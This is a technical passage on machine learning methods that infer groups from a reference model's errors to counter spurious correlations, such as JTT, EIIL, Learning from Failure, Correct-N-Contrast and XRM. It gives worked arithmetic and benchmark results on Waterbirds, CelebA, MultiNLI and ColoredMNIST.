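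Replacing random environments with inferred ones and dropping the penalty raised test accuracy by 51.6 points, more than four fifths of the total gain. Without the penalty, the environments affected training only by changing the weights of the examples. The smaller environment counted as much as the larger one, so each example in it had more weight. Most of the benefit here therefore came from giving more weight to a small set of difficult examples.

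The absolute scores are higher than the methods would achieve in practice, because Creager and colleagues chose each method's best settings from 20 evaluations on the test set, which nobody could do in a real application. They consider the ranking of the methods more reliable than the scores.

### What the environments must have in common

An inferred split can expose one cue and still be a poor basis for invariant learning. In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) derive two conditions that a split must meet to support invariant learning, assuming that the core and spurious features are independent once the label is known.

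The first is label balance, which means that the classes must occur in the same proportions in both environments. Otherwise, even the core feature has a different relation to the label in each. On MultiNLI, Chen and colleagues found that the ratio of one label to another was 2.87 in one inferred environment and 0.17 in the other. Suppose a core feature is three times as common with the first label as with the second. Among examples with this feature and one of those two labels, the first label would make up 90% in one environment and 34% in the other. The invariance penalty would then discourage the model from using the core feature.

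Splitting Waterbirds perfectly by whether the background matches the bird would meet this condition almost exactly, since waterbirds make up 23.2% of the images with a matching background and 23.3% of the others. A real error set may be much less balanced. Waterbirds make up 72% of JTT's error set but only about 20% of the remaining images, so that split would be a poor choice for a method with an invariance penalty.

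The second condition, which Chen and colleagues call falsity exposure, is that every informative spurious feature must have a different relation to the label in each environment. This condition can fail when a dataset has two spurious cues. If the reference model follows the stronger one, such as colour, its errors show only that colour is unreliable. A second cue that is independent of colour given the label will be equally reliable in both environments, as the digit's shape is, so the invariance condition can't distinguish that cue from shape.

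Chen and colleagues tested this on digits with both a misleading colour and a misleading patch. When they chose settings using validation data that resembled the training data, EIIL with the IRM penalty scored 50.6% on the test set, the same as ERM. Splitting the data by the true colour labels did no better (50.7%), so a more accurate reference model would not have solved the problem. Using test data to choose the settings raised EIIL's accuracy to 63.6% and ERM's to 54.5%.

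One proposed method divides the reference model's outputs into ranges within which the output no longer predicts the label, then reweights the examples to balance the classes. With validation data like the training data, this raised accuracy on the digits to 62.5%. After training on MultiNLI, the method scored 69.1% on a test set designed so that the word-overlap shortcut fails, against 65.4% for EIIL and 64.9% for ERM. Adding class weights to EIIL's split did not help on that test (63.9%), which suggests that balancing the labels was not enough by itself.

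### Limits of the invariance penalty

Even with good environments, a model can have zero penalty without being invariant. The penalty uses one average per environment, while the invariance condition has to hold at every value of the representation, so deviations at different values can cancel out. Creager and colleagues prove that, for binned outputs, the same assignment of examples to environments can maximise both the penalty and the violation of the invariance condition. This supports using the penalty to find environments, but it doesn't show that a model with zero penalty satisfies the condition.

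Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, simplify ColoredMNIST to two binary inputs, shape and colour. Shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, while colour does so 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. As the penalty grows, the IRMv1 solution relies on colour more than ERM does. When colour is right only 10% of the time at test, the squared loss is 0.38 for IRMv1, 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the truly invariant predictor. In their experiments with real networks, however, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM.

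The error split would avoid this particular failure if the reference model relied on colour. Kamath and colleagues found that the penalty selects the invariant predictor when colour's average reliability across the environments is between about 29% and 71%. If a model that uses only colour determines the split, colour is right 100% of the time in one environment and 0% in the other, an average of 50%. However, shape is the more reliable cue in this example, so a reference model trained for long enough would rely on shape.

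The penalty's strength is also hard to choose. In a finite sample, the core feature's reliability varies slightly between environments by chance. Kamath and colleagues changed shape's reliability from 75% everywhere to 74.5%, 74.9% and 75.5% in three environments, and changed colour's slightly too. The strict version of the method could then find only a predictor that always outputs zero. A weaker penalty can tolerate such differences, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to set its strength. On the original ColoredMNIST, choosing a model by its performance in the training environments gave a higher test loss than always outputting zero. Arjovsky and colleagues had used test accuracy to choose the settings for IRM, and EIIL's ColoredMNIST experiments reused those settings.

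Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study data in which the spurious features vary along several independent dimensions. For linear models, IRM is guaranteed to discard these features only if there are more environments than spurious dimensions, so EIIL's two environments would be enough for only one dimension. The result assumes that the spurious features follow a bell curve in each environment. Their distribution may be quite different in inferred environments, as Chen and colleagues point out, so the required number of environments is only a rough guide.

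For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the ideal invariant one on almost all the training data and has a penalty close to zero. On test data that differ enough from the training environments, this predictor behaves like one trained with ERM. If the spurious correlations reverse in the test data, its accuracy can fall almost to zero.

Lopez-Paz, one of the inventors of IRM, writes in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) that the evidence for its superiority over ERM "was limited". He gives two reasons. Each class label carries only a few bits of information, which leaves many possible models consistent with the data, and the optimisation problem is hard to solve. Creager and colleagues chose Group DRO, which needs no invariance penalty, for Waterbirds and CivilComments, the two datasets on which they trained large pretrained networks.

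## Upweighting the errors: how a second model is trained

JTT uses the error split without an invariance penalty or group DRO. Its second stage is ordinary training in which errors count for more. Liu and colleagues minimise

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)$$

where the weight $w_i$ is λ for an example in the error set and 1 for any other. This λ is unrelated to the penalty strength in IRM, and setting it to 1 gives ERM. The second model has the same architecture as the reference model and starts from the same pretrained weights.

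In practice, Liu and colleagues upweight the errors by changing the data rather than the loss function. They build a training set with λ copies of each misclassified example and one copy of every other example, then run ERM on it. A hundred copies of an image add as much to the total loss as one copy with a weight of 100, but the copies spread the image's influence over many small updates.

For each dataset, the table gives λ and the second model's maximum training time. The last two columns follow from the sizes of the error sets.

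| Dataset | λ | Maximum epochs | Errors as share of original data | Errors as share of enlarged data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 100 | 300 | about 5% | about 85% |
| CelebA | 50 | 50 | about 9% | about 82% |
| MultiNLI | 6 | 5 | about 30% | about 72% |
| CivilComments | 6 | 5 | about 11% | about 43% |

On three of the four datasets, the second model therefore trains mostly on images or sentences that the reference model got wrong. Liu and colleagues chose λ and the other settings by worst-group accuracy on group-labelled validation data.

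### What the second model sees on Waterbirds

JTT's error set for Waterbirds has about 257 images: 136 waterbirds on water, 49 waterbirds on land, 68 landbirds on water and 4 landbirds on land. With λ at 100, each appears 99 extra times, so one pass through the data covers about 30,200 images instead of 4,795. The number of waterbirds on land rises from 56 to 4,907 (56 + 99 × 49). The same calculation for the other groups shows how the link between background and label changes.

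| λ | Share of waterbirds shown on water | Share of landbirds shown on water | Waterbirds as share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 23% |
| 24 | 78% | 33% | 50% |
| 100 | 75% | 64% | 64% |
| 200 | 74% | 76% | 68% |

In the original data, an image has an 85% chance of showing a waterbird if the background is water and a 2% chance if it is land. At λ = 100, these figures are 68% and 56%, so the background is only a weak predictor of the bird type. The classes are balanced at λ = 24, and waterbirds are more common at higher values.

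At λ = 200, landbirds appear on water slightly more often than waterbirds do, so a model could lower its loss by treating water as weak evidence of a landbird. This reversal, called over-correction, happens because 68 of the 72 landbirds in the error set are on water, compared with 136 of the 185 waterbirds. As λ grows, the share on water therefore rises towards 94% among landbirds but settles near 74% among waterbirds.

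With these counts, the reversal comes at a λ of about 176. The counts are rounded, so an error of one image in each group could put the reversal anywhere between about 164 and 190. Liu and colleagues chose a value safely below that range.

A more accurate error set would need a much smaller λ. If the set contained exactly the 240 minority images, the link between bird type and background would disappear at λ = 19. At λ = 100, only 16% of waterbirds but 84% of landbirds would be on water, making water a strong cue for landbirds. The right λ therefore depends on how many majority images the reference model also got wrong.

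This arithmetic also suggests why worst-group accuracy fell by six points when Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set and kept the other settings fixed. With λ still at 100, the share of waterbirds shown on water would fall from 75% to 18%, while the share of landbirds shown on water would stay at 64%. The removal therefore made waterbirds rarer and also reversed the cue, making water backgrounds more common among landbirds than among waterbirds.

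### Results on four datasets

Liu and colleagues compared JTT with four other methods. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% (97.3%) | 47.2% (95.6%) | 67.9% (82.4%) | 57.4% (92.6%) |
| CVaR | 75.9% (96.0%) | 64.4% (82.5%) | 68.0% (82.0%) | 60.5% (92.5%) |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% (91.2%) | 77.2% (85.1%) | 70.2% (80.8%) | 58.8% (92.5%) |
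| JTT | 86.7% (93.3%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 69.3% (91.1%) |
| Group DRO with true groups | 91.4% (93.5%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

JTT had the highest worst-group accuracy of the methods that do not use group labels in training. Its average gain over ERM was 16.2 points, and Liu and colleagues report that it closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. That figure is the mean of 75% on Waterbirds, 81% on CelebA, 48% on MultiNLI and 95% on CivilComments. Balancing the classes alone matches group DRO on CivilComments, so the 95% is weak evidence that splitting by errors helps. The mean for the other three datasets is 68%.

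JTT lowered average accuracy by a mean of 4.2 points. The drop was largest on CelebA, at 7.6 points, compared with 2.7 for group DRO. One likely reason is that about half of the blond women are in JTT's error set, so the second model is trained on far too many blond people. On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell by four points even though accuracy on the minority groups rose. Those groups have a combined weight of only 5% in the average, so accuracy on the majority groups must have fallen by about five points.

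*Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) reran JTT with three random seeds. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 81.5%, almost the same as in the original JTT results. On Waterbirds it was 83.8%, three points lower than the original, and average accuracy was 89.3%. EIIL with group DRO, run in the same paper, had a worst-group accuracy of 77.2% on Waterbirds and 81.7% on CelebA. JTT therefore beat EIIL by 6.6 points on the worst group of Waterbirds, but its average accuracy there was 7.2 points lower.

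These comparisons vary both the groups a method infers and the way it trains on them. Yang and colleagues separated the two by giving the groups from SPARE, their clustering method, to three training procedures. On Waterbirds, JTT's repetition reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.2% and an average accuracy of 92.0%. Group DRO reached 87.6% and 89.4%, and SPARE's own procedure, which sets how often to sample examples according to their group, reached 91.6% and 96.2%. The choice of training procedure therefore changed worst-group accuracy by up to about five points and average accuracy by up to nearly seven. JTT's result also varied the most between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points against 0.8 for the other two.

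### Keeping the second model from memorising the errors

As with group DRO, extra weight on the errors makes no difference to a network that fits every training image, so JTT has to keep the second model from fitting them all. On Waterbirds, JTT used a penalty on large network weights ten thousand times as strong as the one that worked best for ERM, and a learning rate a hundred times lower. On CelebA, the penalty was a thousand times as strong.

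Other work supports this concern well. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that giving minority examples more weight fails in networks large enough to fit all the data, whereas discarding part of the majority works. They attribute this failure to the networks' tendency to learn solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. A network that uses the spurious cue has to memorise only the minority examples, and giving them more weight doesn't increase their number.

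LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, observed a similar failure when they balanced classes by repeating or upweighting examples of the rarer class. In long training runs on CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose, then fell sharply to a level no better than without balancing. They believe the networks overfitted the minority group within the rarer class, whose few examples appear repeatedly. Stopping training early at a well-chosen point seemed to prevent the collapse.

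JTT repeats examples far more heavily than class balancing does. On CelebA, balancing the classes requires a weight of 5.7 for the rarer class, while JTT gives its errors a weight of 50. On Waterbirds, the second model would be trained 30,000 times on each of the 49 misclassified images of waterbirds on land over a full run of 300 epochs. LaBonte and colleagues did not test JTT's second stage, but their results suggest that its gains depend on the strong penalty and on stopping at the right time.

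Discarding data avoids the repetition but can also remove examples from small groups. Balancing the classes on Waterbirds this way would mean removing about 70% of the landbirds at random, leaving roughly 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. LaBonte and colleagues found that this lowered worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, where the rarer class contains the only small group, discarding data helped. They also found that discarding some of the larger class and then repeating the smaller one did better than either method alone on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

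### Why a fixed error set does better than a moving one

Creager and colleagues describe JTT as a form of distributionally robust optimisation that updates the worst case only once. The CVaR objective updates it at every step and did much worse than JTT on all four datasets. CVaR also ignores every example outside its high-loss set, whereas JTT keeps the examples it does not upweight at a weight of one.

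The high-loss set that the CVaR objective selected changed a great deal during training. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land in this set varied between 1% and 10%, while their share of JTT's error set was a constant 19%. On MultiNLI, the worst group's share of the high-loss set declined steadily.

When Liu and colleagues recomputed JTT's error set during training, frequent updates lowered average accuracy as well as worst-group accuracy:

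| Epochs between updates | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | Never (standard JTT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 77.1% | 72.1% | 86.8% | 88.6% | 86.7% |
| Average accuracy | 89.2% | 86.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% | 93.3% |

Frequent updates may cause a harmful cycle. Suppose the second model learns to classify all 56 waterbirds on land correctly. At the next update they leave the error set, and their effective number falls from 4,907 to 56. If the landbirds on water leave as well, the background once again predicts the label, and the model may go back to relying on it. It then misclassifies the minority images again, and they re-enter the set. With longer intervals between updates, the model may learn to recognize the birds well enough to keep classifying them correctly after the weights change. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

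Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, object to fixed splits for a different reason. They argue that a split based on a separate reference model reflects what that model learned and may not suit the representation the second model is developing. Their method takes the split from an earlier point in the same training run. It averages the representations of each class and measures how much closer each example is to its own class's average than to the nearest average of another class. It then divides the data at the median of this margin and trains with an invariance penalty across the two halves.

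Averaged over the benchmarks, ProME reached 87.0% worst-group accuracy, compared with 83.9% for the best comparable method. The moving reference may not account for the whole gain, because ProME also retrains the final layer on group-labelled validation data and uses those data to choose among saved versions of the network. Wang and colleagues report an improvement before that retraining in a comparison with matched settings. This result is compatible with the table above, since a split taken from an earlier stage of training differs from one that follows the model's latest errors.

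### Training two networks side by side

Learning from Failure, the two-network method of Nam and colleagues, reweights the training examples at every step and still improves on ERM. Each step updates the biased network, sets each example's weight by comparing the two networks' losses, and then uses the weighted loss to update the debiased network, which is the one intended for use.

The biased network's loss, which favours examples it already finds easy, is the generalised cross-entropy,

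$$\ell_{\text{GCE}}=\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}$$

where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. As *q* approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy, −log *p*. The gradient shows what the change does:

$$\nabla\ell_{\text{GCE}}=p^{\,q}\,\nabla\ell_{\text{CE}}$$

Each example's usual influence is multiplied by $p^q$. Nam and colleagues set *q* to 0.7, so an example with *p* = 0.9 keeps 93% of its influence, while one with *p* = 0.01 keeps 4%.

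Generalised cross-entropy removes the pressure that eventually makes an ordinary network learn the core feature. In the earlier example of gradient starvation, the combined influence was 8.5 for the majority and 24.6 for the minority. With generalised cross-entropy, it is 8.4 for the majority and 1.5 for the minority. The minority no longer dominates, so the network can keep using the cue.

In the experiments, a biased network that had partly learned the core feature was almost useless to this method. On the ten-digit version of ColoredMNIST with 99% agreement between colour and digit, the biased network had close to chance accuracy on images with an unusual colour, while an ordinary network classified about half of them correctly. When Nam and colleagues trained the biased network with ordinary cross-entropy instead, the debiased network's accuracy on balanced test images fell from 74.0%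 to 49.9%, about the same as ERM. On the first version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, it fell from 41.4% to 25.2%.

An example's weight is the biased network's loss divided by the sum of both networks' losses. An image with the usual colour might have a loss of 0.02 in the biased network and 0.2 in the debiased one, which gives a weight of 0.09. An image with an unusual colour might have losses of 4 and 1, which gives a weight of 0.8. Nam and colleagues average each example's losses over recent updates to steady the weights.

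When the debiased network learns the image with the unusual colour and its loss drops from 1 to 0.1, the image's weight rises from 0.8 to 0.98. Under the CVaR objective, or with a frequently recomputed error set, the same image would lose its extra weight. Constantly changing weights may do less harm here because they depend on a second network that stays biased, so the method keeps upweighting a hard example after the debiased network learns it.

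### How Learning from Failure can reverse the cue

The same property can make the debiased network overcorrect. On the two-colour ColoredMNIST, it learned to predict against the colour. Creager and colleagues reported accuracies of 15.0% in training and 90.0% at test. A rule that always picks the label opposite to the one the colour indicates would get exactly these results, because the colour indicates the wrong label in 15% of the training images and 90% of the test images.

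A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the images whose colour misleads have *r* times the weight of the others. Digit shape is right 75% of the time in both sets, so the weights do not affect its reliability. The weighted accuracy of the opposite-colour rule is

$$\frac{15r}{15r+85}$$

When *r* is below 1.9, the ordinary colour rule is the most reliable of the three. Between 1.9 and 17, shape is the most reliable. Above 17, the opposite-colour rule is more reliable than shape, and weights of 0.9 and 0.05 are enough to put *r* above 17. The process then reinforces itself, because as the debiased network starts to follow the opposite-colour rule, its loss on images with the usual colour grows, which lowers their weight further.

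JTT could over-correct on this dataset in the same way, but its λ is a fixed number that a researcher can reduce. In Learning from Failure, a researcher can control *r* only indirectly, by adjusting *q*, and Creager and colleagues found the method very sensitive to *q*. With *q* close to 0, it scored 96.6% in training and 30.6% at test, so the network had fitted most of the noisy labels without learning a rule based on shape.

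The danger of over-weighting the minority is probably greatest with two classes. In the ten-digit version that Nam and colleagues used, an image with an unusual colour has one of nine other colours at random. Ruling out the digit that the colour suggests still leaves nine, so a rule that predicts against colour would be right only about 11% of the time on these images. Shape therefore remains the best cue even when the minority is over-weighted, which may be why the method did so well. At 99% agreement between colour and digit, it scored 74.0%, compared with 71.3% for group DRO with true group labels.

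Learning from Failure's success on ten-colour digits did not carry over to other digit datasets. On the five-class version with 99.5% agreement, Zhang and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of zero for both Learning from Failure and ERM, and 74.5% for JTT.

### Contrastive training with the same errors

Zhang and colleagues' method, Correct-N-Contrast, uses a reference model's predictions to choose which images the second model should represent alike. They reason that if waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water have nearly the same representation, the final layer's outputs for them cannot differ much. They formalize this by proving that, within a class, the gap between worst-group loss and average loss is at most a constant times the distance between the groups' representations, plus a term that shrinks as the groups grow.

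For each training image, called the anchor, the method draws two kinds of comparison image. Positives have the same label as the anchor but a different prediction from the reference model, while negatives have a different label but the same prediction. For example, if the anchor is a waterbird on water that the reference model classifies correctly, its positives are waterbirds misclassified as landbirds, ideally because they were on land, and its negatives are landbirds misclassified as waterbirds, ideally because they were on water. With two classes, this anchor's positives and negatives all come from the error set.

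If *z* is the anchor's representation, $z^+$ that of a positive and $z^-$ that of a negative, the contrastive loss is the average over positives of

$$-\log\frac{\exp(z\cdot z^+/\tau)}{\sum_{m}\exp(z\cdot z^+_m/\tau)+\sum_{n}\exp(z\cdot z^-_n/\tau)}$$

where τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near from far. The loss falls when the anchor moves towards the positives, which share its bird but not its background, and away from the negatives, which share its background but not its bird. Zhang and colleagues add this to an ordinary classification loss.

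In their runs, the method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.5%, against 83.8% for JTT and 89.9% for group DRO with true groups. On CelebA, the method scored 88.8%, JTT 81.5% and group DRO 88.9%. On CivilComments, it scored 68.9% to JTT's 69.3%, and its average accuracy was nine points lower. They got their best results by clustering the outputs of the reference model's final hidden layer instead of using its predictions, so part of the advantage over JTT may come from a better division of the data.

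The gain depends on the reference model's outputs. When Zhang and colleagues chose positives and negatives by class alone, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.3%, no better than ERM's 62.6%. When they restored the intended positives, accuracy was 82.2% with negatives chosen only for having a different class, and 86.1% with negatives chosen only for having the same prediction.

They also tested what happens when the division is wrong. They took the true colour labels for the five-class digits, replaced a random share of them, and gave the result to both methods. With no noise, worst-group accuracy was 80.6% for Correct-N-Contrast and 78.4% for JTT. Replacing just 1% of the labels lowered it to 76.5% and 70.2%, and replacing 25% lowered it to 53.2% and 43.6%. Even 1% noise matters because only 0.5% of the digits have an unusual colour. If the replacements are spread evenly over the five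 colours, about 0.8% of the digits would enter the error set by mistake, so false errors would outnumber real ones.

For the same reason, high overall accuracy in guessing the cue can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues report that their reference model identified the background on Waterbirds 94.7% of the time. In the training set, guessing the background from the bird's class alone would be right 95% of the time but wrong for every minority image. Their 84.0% for gender on CelebA is more informative, because men and women are almost equally common among the people without blond hair, so hair colour alone would be a poor guide.

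## Choosing how long to train the reference model

A reference model's errors are useful for splitting the data only during part of its training. At first, the network has not learned the background, so its errors are only weakly related to the background. Later, it memorises the images with misleading backgrounds and stops getting them wrong. JTT and EIIL both depend on someone stopping the training between these two stages.

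### Errors at each stage of training

Waterbirds illustrates both failures. A network that guesses at random misclassifies about half of every group, so its errors have the same mix of groups as the full dataset. It may next learn the class frequencies. A network that always predicts "landbird" misclassifies all 1,113 waterbirds, only 5% of which are on land. Its errors separate the images by class but not by background, as happened with Creager and colleagues' constant classifier on CivilComments.

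At the other extreme, the fully trained network from Sagawa and colleagues would give an empty error set. Their strongly penalised network made about 115 training errors. Its error set would contain only 36 of the 56 waterbirds on land, diluted by about 80 other images.

| Reference model | Errors in training set | Waterbirds on land among them | Their share of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | about 2,400 | 28 | 1% |
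| Always "landbird" | 1,113 | 56 | 5% |
| One epoch, standard settings | about 300 | 52 | 17% |
| JTT, 60 epochs | about 257 | 49 | 19% |
| Strong penalty, no early stopping | about 115 | 36 | 31% |
| Standard settings, 300 epochs | 0 | 0 | none |

The third row estimates the errors on the training images from test accuracy, assuming that the worst group was waterbirds on land. After one epoch, the network that Sagawa and colleagues trained had a test accuracy of 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group. These rates should roughly hold for the training images too, because a network that has seen each image once can hardly have memorised it. The recorded training accuracy on the worst group, 7.1%, also gives 52 errors. The recorded average training accuracy, 86.2%, was lower than the test average, probably because it was measured during the epoch, while the network was still improving.

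Once the network has learned more than the class frequencies, further training shrinks the error set but raises its share of minority images, so neither recall nor precision alone can identify the best stopping time. Liu and colleagues varied JTT's stopping time between 20 and 100 epochs and found that the second model's worst-group accuracy was high from 40 to 60 epochs and lower on either side. With JTT's strong penalty, the error set is unlikely to be nearly empty at 100 epochs. The decline after 60 epochs probably comes from minority images leaving the set, and perhaps also from a weight λ that no longer suits the set's size.

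### One epoch or sixty

Creager and colleagues got their best Waterbirds results with a reference model trained for one epoch, while JTT needed 40 to 60 epochs on the same dataset. Most of the difference comes from the training settings. Creager and colleagues took their ERM settings from Sagawa and colleagues and did not list a separate learning rate for the reference model, so the first column below assumes the standard rate.

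| | EIIL | JTT |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 1 | 60 |
| Images per update | 128 | 64 |
| Updates | 38 | 4,500 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Learning rate × updates | 0.038 | 0.045 |
| Penalty on large weights | 0.0001 | 1 |

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. If the gradients are of similar size, multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives a rough measure of how far the weights have moved from their starting point. By this measure, the JTT and EIIL reference models moved nearly the same distance. JTT does well with 40 to 60 epochs, equivalent to about 0.8 to 1.2 epochs at EIIL's settings, and poorly with 100, equivalent to about two. The errors are consistent with this, since one epoch at standard settings and 60 epochs of JTT give error sets of similar size and composition.

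JTT uses a small learning rate because its second model needs a strong penalty. Sagawa and colleagues had found that stronger penalties required smaller steps to keep training stable. Liu and colleagues used the same learning rate and penalty for both models, so the reference model also took small steps and needed many of them.

The penalty has a moderate effect within those 60 epochs. With the momentum Liu and colleagues used, it would shrink a weight that received no other gradient by roughly a third, but its effect over EIIL's single epoch would be negligible. It has a larger effect in longer runs, where it prevents the network from fitting every image.

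Both methods start from the same kind of ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, so pretraining doesn't explain the difference. It does explain why such short training works, because a network with random weights would be unlikely to learn much about birds or backgrounds in 38 updates.

### What "early" can mean

The number of epochs is a poor definition of "early", and the distance travelled is only somewhat better, because the right distance depends on the dataset. On CelebA, JTT's reference model trained for one epoch at the same learning rate as on Waterbirds. The learning rate times the number of steps was about 0.013, less than a third of the Waterbirds figure.

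How long to train the reference model also depends on the optimiser. On MultiNLI, Liu and colleagues used validation to choose between SGD and AdamW, a variant of Adam, for each of JTT's models. They chose SGD for the reference model and AdamW for the second one. After two epochs, the SGD model misclassified about 30% of the training data and 67% of the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues trained the same type of network with AdamW for three epochs, and it misclassified only 8.5% of the data and 21% of the worst group. The extra epoch explains some of the difference, but SGD probably made the reference model much weaker.

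A definition of "early" that works across datasets has to refer to what the network has learned. Training is early while the network fits most of the examples that agree with the cue and few of those that contradict it. Checking this requires group labels. Overall training error can be measured without them, but choosing a target error requires knowing how often the cue is wrong. On Waterbirds, the target would be 5%, the error of a model that used only the background, but a network can reach the same error by making different mistakes.

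### The cost of stopping at the wrong time

Pezeshki and colleagues measured how much the stopping time matters on Waterbirds, using an earlier method that infers groups from training errors. Worst-group accuracy was 79% with the best stopping time and 68% without early stopping. In the same comparison, ERM reached 61%, so training without early stopping lost 11 of the 18 points that the inferred groups had gained. Group DRO with the true groups reached 87%.

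The 68% is close to the 67.3% that group DRO achieved in the same paper with only the class labels as groups. This is expected if the reference model no longer makes errors on the training data, because splitting the classes by error then creates no new groups. The best point on the curve is well below the 86.7% that Liu and colleagues report for JTT, so the curve is better evidence for the size of the drop than for the highest accuracy such methods can reach.

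Ordinary validation data may point to the wrong stopping time. In *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, Huang, Liao and colleagues ran EIIL on Waterbirds with validation images that had the same link between bird and background as the training images. Validation accuracy was 94.7% with a reference model trained for 100 steps and 95.8% with one trained for 500, but the test result was worse with the 500-step model. This makes sense because a well-trained reference model produces a weak split. The second model can then keep using the background, which helps on validation images where the background usually matches the bird.

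The mistake can cancel the method's benefit. With settings chosen on such validation data, EIIL correctly classified 68.6% of the test images of waterbirds on land, compared with 72.8% for ERM.

### Other ways to limit the reference model

A researcher can use a network too small to memorise the exceptions instead of stopping a capable network early. The researcher then has to choose the network's size rather than its stopping time. Pezeshki and colleagues cite the "too-good-to-be-true prior", a 2021 method that uses a classifier with few parameters. Another example is the 4-million-parameter model that Sanh and colleagues used on MultiNLI. The cues that are easy for a small network to learn may differ from those that are easy for the main model, in which case the small network's errors would expose the wrong cue.

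Correct-N-Contrast limits its reference model with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, according to Pezeshki and colleagues. Results from Sagawa and colleagues suggest that a model limited this way misclassifies fewer minority examples than one stopped early. Their penalised network for CelebA misclassified about 60% of the blond men, compared with 95% for JTT's reference model, and the Waterbirds counts above show a similar gap. A stronger penalty might narrow the gap, but its strength would also need tuning.

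Another option is to change the loss, as Learning from Failure does with generalised cross-entropy. All of these methods limit how well a single model can fit the data, and each has a setting that can make the limit too tight or too loose.

### Repeating the inference

*Repeated Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Mishra and Liu, 2022) makes the reference model more biased by changing its training data. It runs EIIL's search once, keeps the larger of the two inferred environments and trains a new reference model on that environment alone. It then uses the new model to divide the full dataset again, and repeats the process for up to nine rounds.

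Suppose 1,000 examples include 50 that contradict the cue, and the first split removes 25 of them and nothing else. The cue then agrees with the label in 950 of the remaining 975 examples, which raises its reliability from 95% to 97.4%. This makes the cue more useful to the next reference model, which also has fewer exceptions to learn from. Each model can train until it fits its own data, because that data excludes the examples the previous split removed, so the model cannot memorise them.

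Mishra and Liu tested this on handwritten digits pasted onto photographs, where each digit had its usual background in about 98.5% of the training images. Over the rounds, the smaller environment contained a growing share of the images with unusual backgrounds, and the reference model's accuracy on that environment fell. The final model did considerably better than EIIL with a single round of inference. On ColoredMNIST the gain was insignificant, because the first reference model already relied almost entirely on colour.

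Repeated inference can't make up for a first model that hasn't learned to rely on the background. When Mishra and Liu gave about 15% of the digits an unusual background, ERM had enough exceptions to learn the digits themselves and did best of all the methods. Repeated inference still beat a single round but did worse than IRM with the supplied environments. Repetition therefore reduces the need for a biased first model but doesn't remove it. The method's published tests used digits and artificial data, so they don't show whether it would solve the problem of when to stop training on Waterbirds.

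### Inferring several environments at once

Huang and colleagues replace the single reference model with a network that has several output layers, or heads, on top of a shared representation. Their method, EDNIL, gives each head its own environment. If $\ell_e(x,y)$ is the loss of head *e* on an example, the probability that the example belongs to that environment is

$$P(e\mid x,y)=\frac{\exp(-\ell_e(x,y)/\tau)}{\sum_{e'}\exp(-\ell_{e'}(x,y)/\tau)}$$

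where τ controls how sharply the assignment favours the best head. With τ = 1 and losses of 0.1 and 2, for example, the first environment gets a probability of 87%. Training then increases the probability of each example's most likely environment, which lowers the loss of the matching head and raises the losses of the others. On Waterbirds, one head could learn that water means "waterbird" and another that water means "landbird". Most images would go to the first environment and the minority images to the second.

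The heads could also separate the data by class, with one always predicting "waterbird" and the other "landbird". EDNIL discourages this with a penalty that keeps the class proportions similar across environments. The penalty was tested on a version of Adult-Confounded, the census dataset in which sex is a misleading predictor of income. When that correlation was reversed at test time, accuracy was 77.5% with the penalty and 41.3% without it, about the same as ERM's 40.7%.

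Another term uses feedback from the invariant model, which trains alternately with the heads. It discourages splits where that model's average loss differs between environments, so that the heads don't separate examples by the core feature. Without this term, accuracy fell to 72.5%.

EDNIL still starts from a model trained with ERM, but Huang and colleagues found that its Waterbirds results varied less with the length of that training than EIIL's did. EDNIL classified 78.6% of waterbirds on land correctly, ten points more than EIIL in the same experiment, with settings chosen on ordinary validation data. IRM with environments based on the true backgrounds reached 83.2%. The number of heads seems to matter little, at least on ColoredMNIST, where heads beyond the two needed went unused. But EDNIL adds several settings of its own, including the strength of each penalty.

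### Cross-Risk Minimisation

Pezeshki and colleagues propose Cross-Risk Minimisation (XRM), which changes the training labels so that longer training makes the reference models more biased instead of less.

1. Assign each training example at random to one of two networks, called twins. Each twin trains only on its own half of the images.
2. At every update, reduce each twin's loss on its own half, giving the classes equal weight.
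3. For each example, look at the prediction of the twin that does not train on it. With a probability that grows with that twin's confidence, replace the example's label with the predicted class.
4. Continue until training converges, then divide the data according to the twins' mistakes on the original labels.

If there are *K* classes and the held-out twin gives its predicted class a probability of *p*, the probability of replacing the label is

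$$P(\text{flip})=\frac{Kp-1}{K-1}$$

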